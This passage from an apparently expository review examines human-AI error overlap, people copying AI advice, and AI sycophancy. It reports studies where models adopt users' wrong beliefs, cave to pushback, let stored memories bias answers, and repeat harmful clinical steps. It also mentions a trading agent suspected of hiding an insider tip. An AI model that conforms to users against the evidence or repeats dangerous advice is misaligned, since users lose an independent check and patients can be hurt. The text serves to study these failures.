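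The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and both forecasters correctly say 50%. If it happens, both are 50 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 50 points too high. Over many such events their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither forecaster has made a mistake.

Small independent mistakes barely lower the correlation between two forecasters' errors when the outcome is unpredictable. If each forecaster's probability varies around 50% by independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's noise adds 0.01 to their own. The correlation is then 0.25 / 0.26, or 0.96, almost exactly the published figure, even though the forecasters' own mistakes are unrelated.

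A more informative test would compare forecasts only among events with the same outcome. Among events that happened, the outcome is constant, so it cannot make the errors move together, and in the example their correlation is zero. This within-group correlation is also closer to the quantity in Byun and Wilder's theory, which is how two forecasts' errors vary together when the truth is held fixed.

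The size of the reported errors raises a separate doubt. Someone who knows nothing and always forecasts 50% would have a squared error of at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Byun and Wilder report far larger errors, 0.514 for the human experts and 0.451 for GPT-5. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216.

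Those results would make sense if some outcomes in the data were reversed or on a different scale from the forecasts, but the paper's appendix, which describes the questions and prompts, doesn't explain the results. Such a data problem would raise the correlation further, because the human and AI errors would both include it. Until someone resolves this, 0.963 is not good evidence of how much human and AI forecasters think alike.

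The second dataset does not have this problem of scale. In it, people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of effects in 43 survey experiments on topics such as immigration and gender norms, and their errors had a correlation of 0.216. Even that correlation may come partly from error in the experiments themselves. Each experiment estimates the true effect from a limited number of participants, and any error in that estimate becomes part of the measured error of both forecasts.

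With a correlation of 0.216, the AI could still improve the forecast, but only slightly. The best forecast from the human predictions alone had a squared error of 0.00524, and the cautious combination of human and AI forecasts reduced it to 0.00510, an improvement of less than 3%. The human predictions were already much closer to the truth than the model's.

The relationship between the two sets of forecasts also varied by topic. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining the forecasts to data from the other topics, then applied it to immigration attitudes. Its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to immigration studies. On several other topics, a formula fitted to the remaining topics did about as well as one fitted to the topic itself. A user who has learned how an AI's errors relate to their own on one subject can't assume the same will hold on another.

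### When people copy the AI

Overlap also grows when a person sees the AI's answer and adopts it. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance designed to limit this. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, without marking a preferred one. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

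Overall human accuracy hardly moved, but its composition changed a great deal. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On questions that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. The opportunity, error overlap and oracle accuracy in each condition follow from these figures:

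| Condition and model | Human accuracy | Opportunity | Error overlap | Error correlation | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 12.7% | 9.0 points | 0.39 | 78.0% |
| Sonnet's candidates | 61.7% | 7.1% | 14.3 points | 0.62 | 72.4% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 13.2% | 9.7 points | 0.42 | 76.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 8.0% | 15.6 points | 0.68 | 71.4% |

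With assistance, the committees' errors became about as similar to the model's errors as another model's are. Gemini's subtasks made people two points more accurate but lowered oracle accuracy by five points, which shows why human accuracy is a poor guide to the value of assistance.

The changes are roughly what would result if the committees had replaced their own answer with the model's on a random third to half of the questions. Two details of the experiment are consistent with this. On the deception questions, Sonnet sometimes favoured a wrong answer but listed the right one as an alternative. In those cases, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right answer. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

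In one case, a trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip. All three unassisted raters correctly said the report was not deceptive. Three other raters saw Sonnet's candidates, which included an argument that the agent was hiding its reasons, and all three called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have had doubts and followed the argument anyway.

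These comparisons are observational, since the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people to conditions at random. For the robot tasks, only 11 people answered without help, compared with 43 who worked through subtasks. Differences between the groups of raters could therefore explain part of the change, but probably not a fall of about 15 points that appeared with both forms of assistance.

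The overlap figures also compare raters' answers with the model's separate answer to each question, which could differ from the advice the raters saw. On a set of factual questions, the benchmarked models could search the web, but the assistants could not. Sonnet's candidates lowered human accuracy on the full set of those questions by 26 points. Raters could copy an error that the benchmarked model never made, which would lower their accuracy without adding to the measured overlap.

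Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the effect. They showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. Raters could therefore still correct the model, but they improved mostly by agreeing with answers it already had right. This result is based on 122 questions.

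### Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI

In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-examined, clinicians gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the initial overlap in errors can be separated from the effect of the advice. The error correlation uses the first diagnoses. The next two columns show how often clinicians kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, and how often they switched to the AI's diagnosis when it was right and theirs was wrong. All percentages and correlations are calculated from the researchers' published counts.

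| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Error correlation | Kept own right diagnosis | Took AI's right diagnosis | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 0.04 | 91% | 16% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 0.35 | 86% | 41% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 0.16 | 85% | 37% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 0.37 | 85% | 34% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 0.01 | 90% | 81% | 88% |
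| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 0.13 | 78% | 34% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 0.36 | 64% | 77% | 80% |

Only the last three studies showed complementarity, and low error overlap did not predict it. In the knee-scan study, human and AI errors were almost independent. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 95% accuracy, but the final diagnoses were only 77% accurate. The colorectal study had one of the highest error correlations, yet the human and AI together outperformed either alone.

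The overlap figures need some caution because five of the seven AIs were simulated. Researchers chose the simulated AIs' answers, so the errors reflect those choices as well as the difficulty of the cases. The two real systems, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, had error correlations of 0.01 and 0.36. These values are too far apart to suggest a typical one for medicine, and the X-ray study was the smallest of the seven.

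In the first four studies, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right diagnoses when the AI was wrong, which is more than in two of the three successful studies. So although Campagner and colleagues blame those four results on the "dominance trap", their counts don't show that the AI made people less willing to correct it. The larger problem was that clinicians also kept wrong diagnoses. In the knee-scan study, they accepted the AI's correction only 16% of the time.

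When the AI is more accurate than the person, complementarity is harder to achieve even if people's behavior doesn't change, because there are more cases where only the AI is right than cases where only the person is. In the knee-scan study, only the AI was right in 284 cases and only the clinician was right in 223. If clinicians had kept their own diagnosis equally often in both sets of cases, they would have been wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI.

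A much stronger AI may still suppress human correction, but these studies are a weak test of that idea. The AI led by only 3 to 11 points in the four unsuccessful studies, and nobody varied its accuracy while keeping the clinicians and cases the same. The clinicians had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more willing to defend their own judgment than the raters who saw a model's suggestions first.

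## How an assistant takes on its user's view

An assistant can adopt its user's errors, just as people can adopt an AI's. This can happen when the user states an opinion in the question, supplies notes that the assistant repeats, or pushes back until the assistant gives in. A memory feature can also carry over the user's views from earlier conversations, and training can make an assistant inclined to agree. Agreement alone doesn't show that an assistant has adopted its user's view, because the two may agree by coincidence.

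### Separating copying from coincidence

To tell copying from coincidence, researchers can compare a model's blind and exposed answers on the same cases. Suppose they have 100 medical cases with known diagnoses. For each case they write two opinions that a user might hold, one naming the right disease and one naming a particular wrong disease. The model diagnoses every case three times in separate conversations: blind, after the correct opinion, and after the incorrect one. These are invented results:

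| Model's diagnosis | Blind | After the correct opinion | After the incorrect opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right disease | 70 | 91 | 55 |
| The wrong disease in the incorrect opinion | 10 | 3 | 31 |
| Another wrong disease | 20 | 6 | 14 |

After the incorrect opinion, the model agrees with the user on 31 cases. It had already named the same wrong disease on 10 cases when blind, so seeing the opinion accounts for only 21 points of the agreement. This extra agreement is content steering, meaning the user's content appears in the AI's supposedly independent answers more often than in its blind ones. Accuracy falls by 15 points instead of 21 because on six cases the model replaced one wrong disease with another.

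After the correct opinion, agreement rises from 70 cases to 91, which is also 21 points. But the model didn't already agree with the correct opinion on only 30 cases, and it switched to the user's opinion on 70% of them. With the incorrect opinion, there were 90 such cases, and it switched on 23%. These percentages would be about the same if the model had copied its users indiscriminately, so it was checking the opinions against the cases to some degree.

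Researchers also need several answers per case in each condition. A model may give different diagnoses when asked the same question twice, so without repeated answers, a random change can look like the user's influence.

An assistant can often match a user's belief without having seen it, and these matches have to be subtracted to measure copying. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's remembered beliefs mislead models on factual questions. Without access to any memory, Qwen3-8B gave the answer that the memory would have favoured on 27% of questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 19%. When the models could see the whole earlier conversation, these figures rose to 45% and 33%. Counting every match as copying, rather than only the increase, would more than double the apparent effect.

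### An opinion in the question

A single sentence can change a model's answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports a 2025 study in which Keyu Wang and colleagues added statements such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. Models from seven families agreed with the incorrect belief 64% of the time on average, with a range from 47% to 95%. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user's input is a question instead of an assertion.

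When no answer is objectively right, researchers can still compare a model's independent assessment with what it tells the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) did this for seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When replying to the poster, the models changed an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one significantly more often than the reverse.

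The same study used posts stating unpopular opinions. Models that had partly agreed when assessing a post independently often fully agreed when answering the user, or took no position. Declining to take a position is less obviously sycophantic than agreeing, but it also removes a disagreement that could have alerted the user to a mistake.

### When moving toward the user is justified

A user's opinion can be good evidence, especially if the user has examined the patient or knows the subject well. Suppose an AI gives disease A a probability of 60% and disease B 40%. The user says B, and users like this one are right 80% of the time when they choose between these two diseases. If the user's information is independent of the AI's, Bayes' rule multiplies the AI's 60 to 40 odds for A by 1/4. This raises the probability of B to about 73%, so the AI should switch to B.

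If the AI had been 95% sure of A, the same opinion would have lowered its confidence only to 83%, so it should have kept its answer. If the user had relied on the same notes as the AI, the opinion would deserve less weight in both cases, because the AI would already have counted part of the evidence behind it.

Even when the AI is justified in switching to the user's answer, the user may treat its agreement as independent evidence (correlation neglect), although the new answer rests largely on the user's own judgment. New facts cause less of this problem. If a doctor reports a new examination finding, the AI can reason from it and still reach a different conclusion from the doctor's.

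Researchers therefore need to separate reasonable updating from conformity, where a model agrees with a claim because the user made it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

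All four models sometimes followed the false claim, whoever made it. They followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of past accuracy was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's, which a tendency to please the user would not explain by itself.

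In another experiment, the researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This is evidence against conformity, but it is weakened by an instruction in both conditions that the model's score depended only on factual correctness, which could have suppressed any tendency to seek approval. The user's identity still had some effect, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

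These results suggest that models treat a user's opinion mostly as evidence, but give it more weight than an unsupported claim deserves. If so, a model that seems resistant to its user may just be hard for anyone to persuade. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a mix of correct and incorrect suggestions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score much better on a sycophancy test, but it also ignored most of the good corrections.

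Deference to users and acceptance of corrections also depend on some of the same weights in the model. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues located 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

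### Content repeated from the user's notes

An assistant can adopt a user's ideas even when nobody asks it to agree. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 variants of eight models, counting different reasoning levels of the same model as separate variants, and ran each variant 20 times per case in each condition.

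In the blind condition, the model was given only the description of the patient and had to list possible diagnoses and next steps. In the expert condition, it was also given a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, which the researchers had drawn from the journal's published discussion of the case. This list always included the correct diagnosis. In the misleading condition, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

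The models copied a good deal anyway. Without seeing the expert's list, they shared three or more diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs, and after seeing it, in 93.5%. By the subtraction above, steering accounts for 28 points and coincidence for the rest. But for next steps, the share of runs with three or more in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%, so most of that agreement came from steering.

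The clinicians in these runs were simulated, but the researchers also gave GPT-4o lists that real clinicians had written in an earlier trial. The share of runs with three or more diagnoses in common rose from 8% to 79%. GPT-4o was among the most easily influenced models in the main experiment, so the increase would probably be smaller for most of the other models.

With expert input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. All 21 variants improved, with gains of 9.2 to 44.2 points. Misleading input lowered inclusion by 5.4 points on average, and the decline was statistically significant for 14 variants. The loss ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

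Part of the gain from expert input comes from the model repeating the expert's list. The correct diagnosis was already on that list, so a model could include it without understanding why it was right. Suppose a model lists the correct diagnosis in 75% of runs without seeing the expert's list and then, once shown the list, copies 60% of the items it had missed, regardless of their merit. It now includes the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs, a 15-point gain with no improvement in reasoning.

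Lopez and colleagues say their design can't separate echoing from better reasoning, but they found that all 21 variants also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input. Indiscriminate copying would not explain this unless the order of the expert's list revealed the correct diagnosis. A more direct test would compare how often a model adopts the correct diagnosis with how often it adopts the wrong ones on the same list.

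The average gain and the average loss from sharing notes with an AI don't measure equivalent things, so the larger gain doesn't show that sharing does much more good than harm. The misleading list left out the right diagnosis without arguing for a wrong one, and the model could name up to seven diagnoses, so it could still include its own. A confident argument for one wrong disease could do more damage. The gain also adds little to the pair's accuracy, because it comes when the clinician already has the correct diagnosis, while the loss comes when the clinician has missed it.

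**Harmful recommendations.** The models also repeated some of the poor next steps, which clinicians had rated by how much each could hurt the patient. GPT-4o repeated 90% of the mildly harmful steps and 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39% and 11%, respectively.

Compared with answering blind, seeing the clinician's notes increased GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most. The clinician's influence therefore explains very little of Gemini's bad advice, and hiding the notes from it would hardly have helped.

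### Giving in to pushback

A user who disagrees with an answer can also challenge it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an older study of ten models in which just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers. But a changed answer may be an improvement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that Fanous and colleagues (2025) found models gave way to users in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

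Lopez and colleagues measured corrigibility and resilience separately. Corrigibility is the share of a model's initially wrong answers that become right after the user makes a correct argument. Resilience is the share of its initially right answers that stay right after the user makes a wrong argument. An ideal partner would score 100% on both, while a model that always gives in or never changes its mind would score 100% on one and 0% on the other.

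To measure them, the researchers asked each model to choose the most likely diagnosis from its own list. The simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible alternative if it had chosen correctly. In each case, the clinician gave reasons that fitted the case details.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
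| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 12% | 93% |

GPT-4o conformed to the clinician's view almost regardless of whether it was right. It switched to the clinician's diagnosis after every correct argument and 97% of the wrong ones. Even when the clinician argued for a diagnosis that no expert would have considered, GPT-4o accepted it 79% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning was rigid, rejecting nearly all the wrong arguments but also about three quarters of the correct ones.

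Reasoning made GPT-5 harder to persuade, but apparently no better at telling good arguments from bad. Without reasoning, it accepted 86% of correct arguments and 46% of wrong ones, a gap of about 41 points. With reasoning, it accepted 26% and 6%, a gap of about 20 points. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of argument concern different cases, and the cases that GPT-5 still got wrong with reasoning were probably the hardest.

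A rigid model has an advantage in a human-AI pair because its answer remains a separate opinion. But arguing with it rarely works, so a doctor who is right will usually have to overrule it. A doctor who persuades a conformist model can't infer from its agreement who was right.

When clinicians gave reasons for a plausible wrong diagnosis, the effect differed between models. The rate at which GPT-5 without reasoning accepted the diagnosis rose from 17% to 46%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 74% to 43%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment, though they did not test this.

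The test conditions behind these scores favoured correction. The researchers challenged a model only when the right diagnosis was already on its list, and they left out conversations that had begun with misleading notes. Getting a model to adopt a diagnosis that was not on its list could be harder. The models are also older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so their individual scores may not apply to newer versions.

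A user's pushback can be more effective when repeated. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the order of the options. In all three models tested, wrong opinions given over several rounds changed more of these answers than an opinion given in a single round.

### Memory and user profiles

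A user's opinion can influence an assistant's answer even when the user leaves it out of the question, because many assistants store facts about the user and insert them into later conversations. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who once told the assistant that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks neutrally whether it is, the assistant may retrieve that remark and treat it as evidence.

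In tests by Xiang and colleagues, access to the earlier conversation lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 49% to 31%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 74% to 62%. Both models were also less accurate with each of seven specialised memory systems, which retrieve selected memories for each question, than with no memory at all. For three systems that the researchers examined with Qwen3-8B, more than 60% of errors across the whole benchmark occurred after the model had received the relevant memory, so poor retrieval was not the main cause.

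Profiles can also increase agreement with a claim the user states openly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and gave them to 14 models. Their measure, inappropriate agreement, counts only cases where the model agreed with a claim it should have corrected or questioned. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

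A profile belonging to a different user made little difference, so the extra text did not cause the effect. Long conversations had a smaller effect. A conversation with personal content raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from someone else, while an equally long one about science and mathematics lowered it slightly. Personal material may therefore make models more agreeable in general, and more so when the profile fits the user.

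How users presented their claims mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. If real assistants behave similarly, they raise the fewest objections with the people least likely to question their own view.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 people as context when models gave personal advice. Memory profiles made the advice more agreeable by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

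Jain, Park and colleagues also asked the participants how closely political explanations from two of the models matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could infer those views from the chats. An assistant can therefore tilt an explanation toward the user's political position even when the question doesn't mention it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models when stored beliefs could bias an answer. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. The result shows that nearly every model tested has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

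### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that companies train assistants on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree with its users.

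In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues made an influential case that assistants take on their users' views. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study found that sycophancy was widespread in the assistants of the time, and that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, often favoured well-written sycophantic answers.

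Larger-scale measurements from 2026 show a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of people's choices between paired answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid, so agreeing was appropriate.

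This doesn't entirely rule out human approval as a cause. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the difference reached 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. What a model learns from approval may depend heavily on who gives it. The researchers did not train models on these choices, so they couldn't show whether training would turn a small preference into a strong tendency.

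Yang and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released intermediate versions. Each model first learned to predict text, then learned from example conversations, and then from preferences between answers. The researchers tested each version for changing its answer when challenged, agreeing with the user's political and philosophical opinions, and flattering the user in personal advice.

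The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, when the model was trained with rewards for answers a computer could check.

Human approval could still have had an indirect influence, because stronger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) identifies a weakness in the scores. The rate at which answers change depends both on how hard a claim pushes a model and on how firmly the model held its answer. In the earlier example, the same opinion should change the answer of an AI that is 60% sure but not of one that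 is 95% sure. The study finds that the later stages of training mainly affect how firmly models hold their answers. A high rate of changed answers in an early version may therefore reflect uncertainty more than deference.

Approval can also come from an AI, since companies increasingly use a language model to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that well-meant grading instructions can reward agreement. When they asked Claude Opus to write criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria favoured answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised 20 such values and, separately, with criteria that emphasised the opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the values and 36.9% after training on the opposites. The researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect. When they picked 20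 values at random, emphasising a value increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

None of these training studies covers the strongest current assistants, whose developers don't publish the intermediate versions or training data needed for such a test. At least in the small open models, changing only the preference stage would have left most of the sycophancy in place.

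## What happens to joint accuracy when the assistant follows the user

If an assistant abandons right answers to agree with its user, an ideal selector has fewer right answers to choose from. Real people aren't ideal selectors, and they may ignore an assistant that echoes them, follow it and make a mistake they would have made anyway, or still learn something from it. Studies with simulated clinicians can't show which of these happens, because nobody in them makes a final decision. Only a few experiments have measured the effect with real people.

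### A trial that varied who answered first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 US physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they suggested three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

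The assistant was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a physician. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers.

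The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%. Physicians without AI scored 75%, which is the AI-second group's score before consulting the AI. Both ways of using the AI therefore produced human augmentation. Part of the AI-second group's gain could come from looking at the case again, since no group revised its answers without the AI.

The AI alone averaged 87% on 30 of the analyses it wrote without seeing a physician's answer. The paper's abstract gives 90%, as did the 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, but that is probably the median, which the paper reports as 89.5%. The physicians' scores are means, so they should be compared with 87%. The difference between the AI and the physicians who used it is small enough to be due to chance, but neither group showed complementarity, since both averaged slightly less than the AI.

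An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases with an ordinary chat assistant, which barely improved physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their special instructions for the difference between the trials. They may be right, but experience could explain some of it, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

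### How much the AI copied

The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. While running the sessions, a researcher noticed signs that it wasn't. The team therefore compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with the initial answers of physicians in the AI-second group on the same cases.

The AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. After subtracting the coincidental agreement, the effect of seeing the physician's answers on the content of the AI's lists was 45 percentage points for diagnoses and 28 for next steps.

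The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing signs of copying, and it covers just two of the six cases. For diagnoses the gap is 14 analyses against one, which chance is very unlikely to produce. For next steps it is 15 against seven, which is much weaker evidence. The size of either effect could be quite different in the other four cases.

When the AI copies a physician's diagnoses, it has less room to suggest new ones, even if it doesn't endorse the physician's favourite. The AI listed five diagnoses per case, so if three are the physician's own, at most two can be ones the physician hadn't considered.

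### Did the copying lower physicians' scores?

The AI-first group's lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better, with an interval from 1.1% to 16%. That interval is probably too narrow because the test treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four.

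Even if the AI-first group's advantage is real, the AI's copying may not be the cause, because the order of answers also affects the physician. A physician who reads the AI's analysis first may anchor on it, or stay close to its answer. One who has already written down a diagnosis may defend it. Since the AI was more accurate than the physicians, anchoring on its analysis would raise their scores whether or not it copied physicians in the other group.

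A rough calculation shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The AI alone scored 12 points more than the unaided physicians, and the AI-first group gained 10 of those points. If physicians in the AI-second group were just as willing to move toward the AI's answers, their 7-point gain would imply that the advice they saw scored about 83% instead of 87%, a loss that copying could explain. But if the advice still scored 87%, the same gain would mean that these physicians moved only seven twelfths of the way toward it. Everett and colleagues don't report a score for the AI's answers in the AI-second group, which could distinguish the two explanations.

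The groups also differed in whether they could skip the AI's feedback. Immediately after the AI's analysis, the AI-second group saw a table that compared the AI's diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. The AI failed to show the table in 10% of AI-second cases. Six physicians in that group didn't always follow the procedure. Some pasted in only the case, so the AI would have answered without seeing their diagnoses, which would have made the two groups more alike.

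Consulting the AI after answering still did more good than harm. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI corrected many mistakes despite copying from the physicians' answers, though it might have corrected more if it had not seen them.

### When the user's errors appear in the advice

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tracked how individual mistakes passed from the user to the AI and back. They gave 60 people with little chatbot experience four survival scenarios, each with a set of items to rank. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, then submitted a final ranking. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well its top six items matched an expert ranking, with more weight on the highest places.

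People who started with worse rankings received worse advice. When a user's first ranking scored 0.10 lower, the AI's advice scored about 0.05 lower. The first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that weren't in the experts' selection. Each additional wrong item in a user's ranking was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the AI's recommendations.

The researchers also measured what share of a user's wrong items the AI repeated. Final rankings scored 0.09 lower when the AI repeated all of them than when it repeated none. The advice itself scored 0.39 lower, but much of that drop is due to the scoring method, since advice with more wrong items necessarily matches the experts less well.

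These are correlations, and the study has no blind AI for comparison. An item that looks useful but isn't could mislead both a user and GPT-4o independently. The researchers adjusted for the scenario when they predicted final rankings, but they describe no such adjustment in their analysis of advice quality.

Blind rankings from GPT-4o, made without seeing the user's views, would show whether it agreed with the user because of the user's influence or by coincidence. They would also show how well the AI performed alone, which is necessary for judging complementarity.

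### Training users to prompt critically

After the first two scenarios, Koyuturk and colleagues showed every participant a short video about chatbots and their tendency to agree. Then 32 of the 60 participants, chosen at random, learned ways to counter this tendency, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts. Everyone then completed two more scenarios.

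The special training made the AI less likely to rank an item in exactly the same wrong position as the user had. Relative to the change in the group that learned general tips, the odds of this fell to about a quarter (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). Because the researchers assigned the training at random, this is better evidence than the correlations that users' rankings influenced the AI's. If the rankings had matched only by coincidence, teaching people to write different prompts should have made little difference.

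After the training, the AI still repeated about as many of the users' wrong items as before, but in different positions. The training had no detectable effect on the accuracy of final rankings. According to the abstract, it improved the AI's advice, but the reported results show only that the advice resembled the user's ranking less closely. Some of that change may be regression to the mean, because the specially trained group had started with an unusually close match between the order of its wrong items and the AI's.

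Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat items from the conversation simply because their presence makes them more likely to appear in its output. If so, asking for criticism would not be enough while the user's ranking remains in the conversation. The study doesn't test this explanation, and it is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the training. Since both groups watched the video about agreement, it also can't show the effect of awareness of the problem alone.

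### A chatbot instructed to agree

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the amount of copying depended on who answered first. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, controlled the AI's agreement directly. They planted four mistakes in each of two short programs that train a model to make predictions, such as who has a high income, and asked 24 undergraduates to improve the programs. The students knew only the basics of machine learning, so they were likely to misjudge what was wrong.

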